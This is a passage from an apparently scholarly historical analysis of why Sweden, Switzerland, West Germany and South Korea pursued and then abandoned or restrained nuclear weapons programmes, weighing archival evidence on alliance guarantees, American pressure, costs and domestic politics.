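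Swedish officials wondered whether Washington had cut the price for political reasons. In January 1963 the Swedish scientist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb, and added that the United States took a very negative view of the idea. Jonter left the question of motive open in 2001, but his later Physics Today article treats the price cut as a deliberate measure against proliferation.

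The main document on the supposed American guarantee, the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)* of April 1960, promised Sweden nothing. Wennstrom, writing in the Spectator, includes an American promise of nuclear protection among the reasons Sweden gave up its plans, but the policy only told American officials to "be prepared" to help defend Sweden, through NATO or the United Nations, if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone. For Denmark and Norway, they were to carry out existing commitments. They were also to give Sweden no nuclear warheads and to discourage it from making its own. Jonter has found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about the policy.

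Jonter thinks the Swedish high command noticed warmer American behaviour, such as missile sales and closer personal contacts, and concluded that the American umbrella now covered Sweden. He writes in his 2020 paper that most Swedish military planning after 1960 assumed American help. The Commission on Neutrality Policy, which searched archives in several countries and questioned more than 200 people, was more cautious. It found some quiet preparations, including runways on the east coast longer than Swedish aircraft needed and a secure telex line to the US Air Force in West Germany, but no joint war plans or formal guarantee. It judged that Swedish planners had low expectations of rapid help. The two accounts may differ partly because many American papers from the 1960s were still secret when the commission reported in 1994.

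A Swedish defence committee whose work led to the 1968 defence decision publicly hinted at outside nuclear protection. It argued that any attacker would have to reckon with nuclear weapons being used against the attack, even though Sweden had none. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls this "a most astonishing logic". The argument is a reasonable guess about Soviet caution, but Sweden had to infer this protection because it had no real guarantee.

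The order of events also counts against the claim that the guarantee made the bomb unnecessary. Erlander had doubts in 1957, and his party had settled on waiting by December 1959, months before the American paper. The high command had believed since the late 1940s that Sweden could not hold out for long without Western help. In 1953 officers told ministers that this help would consist mainly of strategic bombing, yet Swedlund asked for a Swedish bomb a year later. Belief in American protection did not by itself end the military's demand for a bomb. It probably made it easier for officers and Conservatives to give way in the 1960s, when money was short and the public had turned against them.

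### Switzerland: a declared aim without a programme

Switzerland went further than Sweden in its statements but built much less. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a government historian's account based on internal files, begins with a study commission that the government appointed in 1946. The defence minister told parliament that Switzerland had no plans for nuclear arms, which was a loose interpretation of the commission's secret instructions. In March 1957, months after the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising, the chief of the general staff convened a secret group to study how Switzerland might acquire nuclear weapons.

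On 11 July 1958, the same month as the Swedish parliament's vote, Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, declared that the army must have the most effective weapons to protect the country's independence and neutrality. "This includes nuclear weapons," it added, in the translation in the Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019).

In private the government was more cautious. That October a foreign ministry lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, assured the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly. France broke the monopoly in February 1960. A month later the chief of the general staff asked permission to seek offers from all three older nuclear powers and to propose to France and Sweden that they cooperate on tests, but the Federal Council refused.

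Swiss voters twice rejected limits on nuclear weapons proposed by opponents of the bomb. On 1 April 1962 they voted 537,138 to 286,895 against banning nuclear weapons from the country. In May 1963 they voted 451,238 to 274,061 against a Social Democratic proposal to require a referendum before the army could acquire them. These results show that most Swiss who voted did not want to restrict the government's options. They are weaker evidence that people wanted a bomb, since neither vote was on whether to acquire one.

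By November 1963, Swiss military planners had a 58-page study of domestic nuclear weapons production. They estimated the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years using enriched uranium, or 2.1 billion over 27 years using plutonium. They wanted 50 bombs for the Mirage fighter and considered underground tests inside Switzerland. The study alarmed the Americans, who had apparently heard about it while the Swiss were still writing it.

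The purchase of Mirage fighters then led to the collapse of the Swiss nuclear weapons project. On 24 April 1964 the government asked for about 570 million francs more for the aircraft, on top of the 871 million it had requested in 1961. The same day, the chief of the general staff applied for 20 million francs to search for uranium and study centrifuges and weapon design. Parliament set up its first modern commission of inquiry, which found that the executive had misled it. Parliament cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57, and the chief of the general staff and the air force commander both left. In June 1964 the Federal Council allowed the nuclear planners one expert.

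The planners later asked for a staff that would grow to 52. Nello Celio, who became defence minister in 1967, approved two or three people. After he moved to the finance ministry, the ministry refused to provide 1.5 million francs for centrifuge work. Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969.

The Swiss National Museum attributes Switzerland's signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pressure from the superpowers. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks Swiss plans may have spurred American work on the treaty, but doubts that Washington aimed it specifically at Switzerland. Pressure may well explain the signature, but it explains less about the programme, which had lost its funding five years earlier.

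Switzerland did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1977. In April 1969 its defence ministry had set up a small Working Committee for Nuclear Issues to keep the country able to build a bomb if the treaty collapsed, especially if Germany acquired nuclear weapons. The museum describes this as a secret weapons programme that continued until 1988, but that overstates its scale. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years, and its work cost 67,949 francs from 1970 to 1972. At one stage its members tried to work out how to obtain natural uranium. Nobody remembered that the state already had five and a half tonnes in a powder factory, or that a magazine had written about the store in 1958. In 1988 the committee asked the government to dissolve it.

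### The two cases compared

| | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Soviet invasion, probably as part of a wider war | Soviet attack in a European war; fear of a German bomb |
| Cost | 1.95 billion kronor for 100 weapons (1965) | 720 million to 2.1 billion francs (1963) |
| Public opinion | Turned strongly against the bomb | Rejected a ban and a compulsory vote |
| Outside pressure | American opposition and conditions on nuclear fuel | American unease; pressure to sign the NPT |
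| Practical end | Budget refusal, 1966 | Budget refusal, 1964 |
| NPT ratified | 1970 | 1977 |

Public opinion was the largest difference between the two countries, yet they reached the same result. An anti-nuclear majority cannot have been necessary for restraint, although in Sweden it probably made the decision hard to undo. Both governments saw a serious threat, but both declined to spend fairly small sums on the next stage of work, and neither needed the fear of discovery to stop it. On Monteiro and Debs's theory, a neutral state under serious threat and without a reliable protector should want the bomb. Perhaps both quietly counted on NATO, whose members stood between Switzerland and the Soviet army. Statewatch's *Montgomery memorandum cast shadow over Swiss neutrality* (1995) reports a 1956 British paper describing a secret deal for Switzerland to join the alliance if Europe was attacked.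 However, the decisions that Stussi-Lauterburg recounts depended on money, parliament and the treaty.

Swiss restraint depended on information about Germany. Swiss planners kept the option to build nuclear weapons because they were unsure what Germany would do, so the NPT could reassure them only as far as they trusted it to reveal or prevent a German bomb.

### The question returns

Sweden applied to NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As a member, it has accepted the alliance's nuclear deterrence and has written protection in place of the unwritten protection it had before. Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, note that European leaders are already reconsidering how far they can rely on American guarantees, and France now offers protection of its own. They advise the Nordic governments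 to work together on arms control and on reducing nuclear risks. Wennstrom points out that Sweden could leave the NPT by invoking its "supreme interests" and return to its old blueprints. He sees its lack of an enrichment or reprocessing plant as the main obstacle. The lack of a reprocessing plant was also one of the gaps in 1968.

The Swiss government still prefers to preserve its freedom of action. On 1 April 2026, exactly sixty-four years after voters rejected the first proposed ban on nuclear weapons, the Federal Council recommended that they reject an initiative to join the UN treaty prohibiting such weapons. According to the FDFA's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026), a foreign ministry press release, the government remains in favour of a world without nuclear weapons.

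## Archival evidence: West Germany, NATO and shared nuclear weapons

Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, which made their decisions without an ally, West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and, from the late 1950s, American nuclear weapons on its soil. Its leaders still joined a plan to build a bomb, and for another decade they avoided promising never to have one. This suggests that a guarantee alone does not remove a state's interest in the bomb.

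### A promise with gaps

In 1954 the Western allies agreed to let West Germany rearm and join NATO on condition that it renounced nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to produce them on West German territory. Schrafstetter (2024) points out in *The Long Shadow of the Past* that this left him free to acquire weapons from someone else or to make them with partners abroad. Adenauer also thought the promise could lapse. He told President Kennedy that it held only as long as circumstances stayed the same, and claimed that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had accepted this. American officials could not confirm the claim and doubted that the argument had much legal standing.

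Adenauer had reasons to want more than a promise of protection. A 1955 NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war on the alliance's own territory, with more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that Admiral Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Eisenhower's government denied any such plan, but Adenauer wrote that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) treats this fear of withdrawal as the trigger for what followed. In October Adenauer moved Franz Josef Strauss from minister for atomic affairs to minister of defence.

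By December 1957 West Germany, France and Italy had begun a joint project to develop nuclear weapons, known as FIG after their initials. The project was only partly secret. Adenauer had mentioned possible Franco-German production on French soil at a press conference in February 1957. In February 1958 a British diplomat was asking which arms the three governments' agreement covered, Chauvel (1958) reported to Paris in *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau*. Washington knew of the cooperation but was unsure how far it involved nuclear weapons.

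Charles de Gaulle cancelled the nuclear project in June 1958, soon after returning to power in France. The archive's summary of the Italian Ministry of Defense's *Tripartite Military Agreement* (1960) describes progress reports by the agreement's sub-commissions on co-owned nuclear weapons, dated two years after the cancellation. The sub-commissions may have outlived the project, but this is weak evidence that any weapons work continued.

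West Germany's one known attempt to build a bomb ended because a partner pulled out, not because of inspections or American threats. The risk of detection may have mattered more afterwards. Lanoszka argues that West Germany could not easily start again, because no other neighbour was likely to join it and a national programme risked discovery and censure. That is a reasonable inference from West Germany's position, but a statement from a German minister confirming it would make it stronger.

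### American bombs, German aircraft

Meanwhile Bonn was gaining shared access to American nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Europeans doubted that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs, and Eisenhower offered to involve them more closely in nuclear defence. In March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, agreed to equip the army with systems that could deliver American tactical nuclear weapons. Under the "dual-key" arrangement, the Germans held the delivery systems and the Americans kept custody of the warheads, so neither could use the weapons without the other.

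NATO calls this nuclear sharing, and it still exists. According to Ethik und Militär's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence and Participation* (2020), the United States stores nuclear bombs in Germany, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, and the host countries' pilots would drop them once the American president authorised it. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was content with the German arrangement "so long as the key of the cupboard is in American hands", but his foreign secretary worried that the Germans would eventually refuse to accept American control.

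Nuclear sharing gives Germany no weapon that it can use alone. Kieninger (2020), in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, describes the value of sharing to Bonn as political, because it gave West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear planning and tied the country's fate to that of its allies. During the Cold War, West German territory was the most likely place for the shared weapons to explode.

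Public opposition did not stop Adenauer from accepting American weapons. The 1958 vote set off mass protests by trade unionists, Protestants, Social Democrats and scientists, including the physicists of the Göttingen manifesto. But Adenauer's party had just won an absolute majority, and the Social Democrats dropped the campaign after losing a regional election in July 1958. In Sweden, where the governing party was divided, a campaign in the same years helped to turn it against the bomb.

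### The fleet that only Bonn wanted

The Eisenhower administration next proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of surface ships with nuclear missiles and crews drawn from several NATO countries. Kennedy took up the proposal and told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make it harder for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons of their own. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, an introduction to declassified American and British records, also quotes a Soviet diplomat's objection that physical contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease".

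The allies disliked the scheme too. British ministers wanted to keep at least the appearance of an independent deterrent, and de Gaulle wanted a truly independent one. Other European governments thought the scheme cost a lot for a small gain in security. Kennedy himself suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they realised how little they were getting for their money. Moscow made clear that it would sign no non-proliferation treaty while the fleet remained a possibility, and in December 1964 the Johnson administration quietly began to drop the idea. Ludwig Erhard, Adenauer's successor, had staked his prestige on it, and his government fell in 1966.

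In its place, Bonn got a seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO committee that first met in April 1967. The group let allies without nuclear weapons see information about nuclear plans and discuss them, but it did not decide when to use the weapons.

### Signing the treaty

The new "grand coalition" of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats split over the NPT. Strauss, now finance minister, wrote to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would "fight against" the treaty. Opponents called it another Versailles. Officials feared that Soviet inspectors would spy on the civilian nuclear industry, and that Moscow would use the treaty's vague wording to attack nuclear sharing. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper for the trip to Adenauer's funeral, attributed the trouble to a single unspoken consideration, the Germans' reluctance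 to give up access to atomic military power for ever without some progress towards reunification.

West Germany won several changes to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, would carry out inspections under IAEA rules, and the treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely. The United States also accepted that a future European federal state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France was a member.

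These concessions did not end the dispute over signing. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, argued in July 1968 that his policy of détente with the Eastern bloc would not be credible unless West Germany signed the treaty. The next month Soviet forces crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, and the treaty's opponents hardened their position. Kiesinger postponed the decision until the elections of September 1969, which made Brandt chancellor. Brandt signed on 28 November, and parliament ratified the treaty in 1975.

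West Germany had meanwhile acquired enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power reactors would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. The reactors were civilian, but they and Bonn's reluctance to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. Lanoszka classes this policy as hedging.

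### Did Washington reassure Bonn or threaten it?

The French-Italian-German (FIG) project should not have happened if American protection had removed the need for a German bomb, as the most common account holds. Adenauer did rely heavily on that protection. Washington had to keep renewing it, perhaps because, as the British defence minister Denis Healey remarked, reassuring Europeans took far more credibility than deterring Russians.

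Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a protector may also need to threaten to abandon its ally. An exposed state can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it wants both the guarantee and the bomb. The protector therefore has to make protection conditional on the ally giving up the bomb. Like Debs and Monteiro's "sticks", this works only on a dependent ally. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite being protected. Protection therefore often fails to prevent interest in nuclear weapons, but we cannot tell from this count whether those countries would have been more interested without it. Answering that requires statistical comparisons.

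Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, praises Gerzhoy for explaining West Germany's interest in the bomb, which Monteiro and Debs cannot explain. Their theory implies that Bonn should have had no such interest, because the United States shared its one serious threat, the Soviet Union, and gave it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history. Monteiro and Debs could reply that Adenauer thought the commitment less reliable than it was, but their theory would then again depend on what leaders feared.

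Miller also asks what counts as adequate reassurance. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation, but the loss of the MLF seems to have revived German interest in nuclear weapons, which suggests that a share in controlling them also mattered. He also asks why allies did not foresee that Washington would punish them for seeking the bomb. They may have hoped to keep their programmes secret or to trade them for something. Miller's own answer, drawn from his work on sanctions, is that Washington had no reputation for enforcement before the 1970s. That fits the 1950s well, since Eisenhower did not object in principle to a German bomb.

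Lanoszka argues that alliance treaties rarely commit the protector to a particular response and that no higher authority can enforce them. Allies therefore look at what the protector has put at risk, and soldiers are the most convincing stake because an attack would kill some of them and draw their government in. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch joked that he needed only one British soldier, and would make sure that he was killed. Soldiers can also slow an invasion without anyone using nuclear weapons.

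Lanoszka expects an ally to begin nuclear work when its protector plans large withdrawals without consulting it. Stopping that work is harder than preventing it, because the protector has to restore trust it has just damaged, and threatening to leave confirms the fear that started the programme. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure works better than such threats, provided the ally depends on the protector for trade or nuclear supplies.

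West Germany was growing rich and was hard to pressure in this way. Washington wanted it to buy American arms to offset the cost of keeping troops there, which was draining American gold reserves. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, linked the payments to the troops' presence, but Bonn paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion promised in the first year of the 1964 agreement. Lanoszka takes this as a sign that Washington had little leverage. The comparison with nuclear policy has limits, because a government can pay late without losing its protector, and openly seeking the bomb would have been much riskier.

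Lanoszka's emphasis on troops fits the German record imperfectly. The FIG project began more than a year after the Radford scare and only two months after Sputnik, so Bonn may have been reacting to the Soviet ability to strike American cities. In 1967 Washington and Bonn agreed on the withdrawal of 35,000 American military personnel, yet West Germany signed the NPT two and a half years later. Lanoszka could answer that his theory concerns unilateral withdrawals and this one was negotiated. Status mattered too. Adenauer feared that without nuclear arms his country would become a "discriminated third-rate power", a concern that more American troops would not have addressed.

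Marina Henke argues in *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* (Engelsberg Ideas) that three chancellors used the possibility of a German bomb to win concessions in the 1960s. Adenauer got little because West Germany could not yet make the material for a bomb, Erhard got the seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, and Kiesinger got changes to the treaty. Lanoszka's theory instead assumes that allies who do nuclear work really want the technology, because bluffing is dangerous. The two readings are compatible if Adenauer wanted a bomb in 1957 and his successors mainly wanted others to think they might build one.

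### Documents that could separate the accounts

Each explanation implies something different about what German files should contain.

| Explanation of German restraint | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The guarantee removed the need | Ministers giving American protection as their reason to drop the bomb, before any threat |
| Washington threatened to leave | A report of the threat reaching the chancellor, followed by a change of policy |
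| Troop levels decided the matter | Interest rising with planned withdrawals and falling when Washington dropped them |
| Bonn was bargaining | Instructions to hint at a bomb in talks, without work on one |
| Domestic politics decided it | Policy changing with the governing coalition while American behaviour stayed the same |

The best evidence for an American threat comes from the Allied side. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe. The remark shows what Kennedy was prepared to consider, but it matters to Gerzhoy's theory only if the Germans heard something like it.

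According to the American record, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, warned Rainer Barzel in February 1968 that West Germany would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed if it refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons. Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, was there as Kiesinger's envoy. Gerzhoy treats the warning as decisive. Lanoszka replies that Barzel left it out of his written report to Kiesinger, that Bonn had already decided against its own bomb, and that Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Barzel may have passed the warning on in person, but the link between the threat and West Germany's decision has not yet been established.

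After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked the foreign ministry to assess what would happen if West Germany stayed out of the treaty. The Wilson Center's introduction to the ministry's papers, *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, shows how far the diplomats disagreed. One ambassador expected only "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats. Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in the ministry, warned in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor* (1968) of severe strain with the United States, isolation within NATO, heavier Soviet pressure, possible trouble in buying nuclear fuel, and a loss of trust in Germany everywhere. He doubted that Bonn could hold out for years against pressure to sign without doing itself too much harm.

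Hauber did not predict that American troops would leave. One would expect a secret assessment of this question to mention any clear threat from Washington, although a specialist might not have known what Rostow had told Barzel. The note fits Lanoszka's view that alliance pressure was real but diffuse. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr likewise worried in 1968 about "straining our relationship with our protector". Dependence on the United States could produce that worry without an ultimatum.

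These papers explain why West Germany signed better than they explain why it did not build a bomb. Hauber assumed throughout that Germany did not want control of nuclear weapons, and Gerhard Schröder, the defence minister, told his American counterpart the same in February 1969. In May 1963 the White House had ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to watch for secret Franco-German nuclear work, and a State Department study found no evidence of any. Explaining why Bonn did not try again after June 1958 would require papers from Adenauer's and Strauss's last years together in government, especially any that discuss the chance of being caught.

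Brandt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty within weeks of taking office, while the Nixon administration was applying little pressure, so the change of coalition explains the timing. The NATO alliance explains why even reluctant Christian Democrats thought West Germany would have to sign eventually.

### Doubting the guarantee again

When Brandt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, his government attached conditions. According to *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026), these included that NATO's collective security remain intact, that the American nuclear guarantee continue and that Europe be free to unite. Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that settled its unification, and the subject largely disappeared from German politics.

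Debate over German nuclear weapons has returned over the past decade, most sharply since Donald Trump's re-election in 2024. A brigadier general at the armed forces' leadership academy said in January 2026 that Germany needed its own tactical nuclear weapons, and some politicians in the far-right AfD have called for a German bomb. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has ruled one out. In February 2026 he announced that he and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had begun talks on European nuclear deterrence within NATO. Macron had already suggested that French weapons might protect France's partners. Merz wants any French or British protection to supplement the American umbrella. *Le parachute de secours*, a French analysis published by Politique Internationale, distinguishes supplementing the umbrella from a case in which Washington has broken its commitment to Europe, and urges preparation for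 the second.

France's offer would keep French weapons under French control, which is compatible with the NPT, but Germany would again depend on the judgement of one foreign president. Adenauer found that dependence "awful" in the American arrangement. A jointly owned force would give Germany more say, but Hauber understood the treaty in 1968 to allow a European nuclear power only if a federal state succeeded France or Britain, with no intermediate steps. In her foreword to Kühn's *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2024), Catherine Kelleher, a historian of the earlier debates, doubted that Berlin was ready to take the lead that a French-led deterrent would require.

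Henke estimates that Germany would need three to five years to build a small arsenal with full political commitment, and notes that it closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023. She cites a poll in which 64 per cent opposed a German bomb and 31 per cent supported one. Payne reports a survey in which respondents split evenly and others in which a majority were opposed.

Payne also observes that German commentators mostly doubt America's political commitment and seldom mention the size of its forces in Europe. This fits poorly with Lanoszka's argument that allies trust deployments more than words. He could reply that the talk has not become a programme, and that large withdrawals would be the better test. On Gerzhoy's account, Washington has also lost leverage, because a threat to abandon an ally for building the bomb loses its force when the ally already expects to be abandoned.

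## Archival evidence: South Korea and Taiwan, allies pressed to stop

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States far more than West Germany did, and in the 1970s American officials threatened both directly. Both governments gave up plants that would have produced plutonium for a bomb, and both later returned to nuclear work. Most of the available papers are American, so they reveal much more about what Washington told its allies than about how the rulers in Seoul and Taipei interpreted it.

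### Park Chung-hee loses a division

In 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since the early 1960s, in a raid on the Blue House, his official residence. Park asked Cyrus Vance, President Johnson's envoy, to promise automatic American retaliation for any similar attack, and Vance refused. Park still did not start a nuclear weapons programme then.

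In July 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies should supply most of the soldiers for their own defence, although the United States would keep its treaty commitments and nuclear umbrella. When Nixon met Park a month later, he avoided saying anything definite about American troops in Korea. Park had sent more than two divisions to fight in Vietnam and assumed this would spare him any cuts. In March 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 of just over 60,000 troops, by the middle of 1971. Park called the announcement a "profound shock". That August Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse by saying in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years.

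In the second half of 1970 Park set up the Agency for Defense Development and a secret Weapons Exploitation Committee of senior officials, which voted unanimously for a nuclear weapons programme. Lanoszka argues that Park was reacting to the loss of American soldiers, since the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed. He admits that no direct evidence links the withdrawal to the nuclear decision. The timing supports him, but Nixon's approach to China was also alarming Seoul at the time.

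It is also unclear how far Park meant to go. *Nuclear Bargaining*, an MIT thesis (Reardon 2010), relies heavily on a 1978 report in which the CIA concluded that Park had never decided to build bombs. Oh Won-chol, one of Park's main advisers, later said that Park wanted to be able to make a weapon at a few months' notice, as a "card" to use with other governments. A former head of the joint chiefs of staff, however, remembered a 1970 master plan to produce one. If the CIA was right, Park was hedging. But the distinction mattered little to Washington, because being a few months from a bomb requires almost all the same plants as having one.

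### Buying the plutonium route

In 1972 the defence agency's bomb design team consisted of one physicist and an explosives expert. By the end of 1973 the agency had a plan for a nuclear capability within ten years, for $1.5–2 billion. In late 1974 it enlarged the design effort as Project 890, which had a few dozen scientists with doctorates and a larger group working on missiles. According to the CIA, the designers quarrelled, lacked competence and made little progress.

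South Korea tried to buy facilities for producing plutonium from foreign suppliers. It negotiated with Canada for a research reactor of the type that had supplied India's plutonium, and for a heavy-water power reactor. It asked a Belgian company for a plant to make reactor fuel containing plutonium, and a French company for a small reprocessing plant. South Korea could justify all of these on civilian grounds because it was industrialising fast and importing most of its energy. The French plant could have treated only 1 per cent of the used fuel from South Korea's first power reactor, but that would have yielded enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

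India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials look more closely at purchases of nuclear technology, and by December the embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was starting a weapons programme. Canada dropped its sale of a research reactor to South Korea.

### What Washington threatened and what it offered

American officials first pressed South Korea to ratify the NPT, which it had signed in 1968. In March 1975 they let Seoul know that $79 million in loans and $157 million in loan guarantees for Kori-2, a planned American power reactor, were under review and that ratification would help. Canada also made ratification a condition for its power reactor. South Korea's parliament ratified the treaty on 20 March, but the weapons work continued. Park gave up little by ratifying, since the treaty allows reprocessing, and membership made his purchases look more respectable.

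Reardon thinks Park misjudged how strongly Washington would object. Israel had secretly built the bomb and Japan had the means to separate plutonium, and both still had American support. In June 1975 Park told the Washington Post that South Korea could build nuclear weapons and would have to if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella. Three months later Seoul went ahead with the French reprocessing deal.

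The table lists the main American messages to South Korea in these two years.

| When | Who | Threat | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | President Ford, in Seoul | – | Troops would stay at existing levels |
| June 1975 | James Schlesinger, defence secretary, in public | – | The United States might answer a Northern attack with nuclear weapons |
| August 1975 | Schlesinger, to Park | A South Korean bomb could disrupt the security commitment | Otherwise the commitment would last |
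| Autumn 1975 | Philip Habib, senior diplomat, to South Korea's ambassador | A firm demand to cancel the French plant | – |
| December 1975 | Richard Sneider, ambassador, to the science minister | The plant would put finance, technology and the "vital partnership" at risk | More technology, and access to reprocessing under American control |
| December 1975 | Ford, announcing his "Pacific Doctrine" | – | No settlement on Korea without Seoul's participation |
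| May 1976 | Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary, to his South Korean counterpart | A review of the whole relationship | – |

American officials objected to how the French plant would look and the trouble it would cause, without directly accusing Park of running a weapons programme. This let him cancel the plant without admitting to one.

The American threats to abandon South Korea are less well documented than the threats to withhold money and reactors. The report of Rumsfeld's warning comes from a 1995 interview in a Korean magazine. A former congressional aide said, also in an interview years later, that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger threatened to withdraw the security guarantee. Lanoszka finds no document in which an American official clearly threatened to end the alliance. He gives more weight to an undated note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whom Sneider told about his orders.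 According to the note, Sneider was to tell Park that if South Korea went ahead, the United States would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons from the country.

If that note is accurate, Washington threatened to withdraw part of its protection, not end the whole alliance. That would make the case weaker evidence for Gerzhoy, who emphasises threats of abandonment. Lanoszka also doubts that Park would have believed a threat to leave altogether, since an American departure would have unsettled all of East Asia.

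South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, later said that his government had cancelled the deal. American diplomats had pressed Paris as well as Seoul. Project 890 continued until December. The CIA attributed its end to both American threats and the team's limited technical progress.

Meanwhile, Ford's government was careful not to repeat what had started the programme. Kissinger told the defence secretary that planned changes to American forces in Korea were "inadvisable". In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were cutting down a tree in the demilitarised zone. American forces responded by sending in a military convoy to finish cutting down the tree, with bombers and helicopters close by.

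### Carter's withdrawal plan revives the option

Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election after promising to take American forces out of South Korea. That November, according to the historian Seung-Young Kim, Park told his senior economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully "without making much noise". In May 1977 Carter ordered the withdrawal of ground troops, starting with one brigade by the end of 1978. According to Lanoszka, the withdrawal was planned to finish in 1982.

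South Korea's foreign minister now raised the nuclear option in public, telling a parliamentary committee that a sovereign state could make its own judgement if its security required it. In October 1978 a South Korean general told an American diplomat that Seoul would break its NPT obligations if American troops left as planned. Carter wanted Park told that any move to make nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls this threat empty, because Carter was already proposing to change that relationship drastically.

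Some South Koreans did not realise that they had a nuclear guarantee. In mid-1977 a nuclear scientist suggested to Ambassador Sneider that the United States could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. Sneider was astonished, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Other South Koreans explained that they had always taken the weapons themselves as the promise. Washington thought the guarantee too obvious to state, but they evidently did not find an unstated one very reassuring, and they wanted a public statement if the weapons were going to leave with the troops.

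It is uncertain how much weapons work resumed after Project 890 ended, though the research establishment survived. In late 1976 Park created an institute for nuclear fuel, which bought a French laboratory for examining used reactor fuel. The heavily shielded rooms, or "hot cells", in such a laboratory can also be used to separate plutonium. In September 1978 South Korea tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Former officials told the Associated Press in 1995 that the country had been close to a bomb and that Park had planned to unveil one in 1981. Reardon treats the end of the formal bomb project in 1976 as well established, but stresses that almost nothing is known about the decisions made in Seoul afterwards. The documents are better evidence of renewed hedging than of a second bomb programme.

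Carter personally asked Park and Giscard to drop a new deal on nuclear fuel technology, and South Korea bought two American reactors instead. In 1979 it also accepted a limit of 180 kilometres on the range of its missiles. Carter abandoned his planned troop withdrawal after moving only a token number. Congress and his own military had opposed it, and new intelligence suggested that North Korea's army was stronger than previously thought.

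### Chun Doo-hwan ends the programme

Park's assassination in October 1979 did not by itself settle whether South Korea would pursue nuclear weapons. General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup the next year and urgently needed American recognition. Ronald Reagan received him at the White House in early 1981, promised to keep American ground forces at their existing level indefinitely, agreed to sell F-16 fighters that Carter had blocked, and confirmed South Korea's access to civilian nuclear technology and finance.

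Chun dismissed about thirty senior staff from the defence agency in 1980 and another 800 employees in December 1982. He also stopped the missile programme, partly because of its cost.

Reardon interprets this as a bargain and uses it to argue more generally that threats won quick but limited concessions from an ally, whereas assurances produced lasting agreement. The order of events is consistent with this, since three rounds of threats had left Park's nuclear ambitions in place. No primary source confirms an explicit trade, as Reardon acknowledges, but diplomatic cables show that the two governments discussed proliferation during the visit. Reagan also gave the assurances to a new leader, Chun, who had not started the programme and had an unusual need for American approval. With only one such case, it is hard to separate the effect of Reagan's promises from that of Chun's weak position at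 home.

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about two sets of experiments it should have declared. Scientists had separated a very small quantity of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Reardon finds no sign that either belonged to an organised weapons programme. Lanoszka counts the violations of the early 1980s as evidence that American pressure did not fully end South Korean interest in nuclear weapons. The small quantities favour Reardon's reading, but the government kept the plutonium work from inspectors for 22 years.

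### Taiwan after China's test

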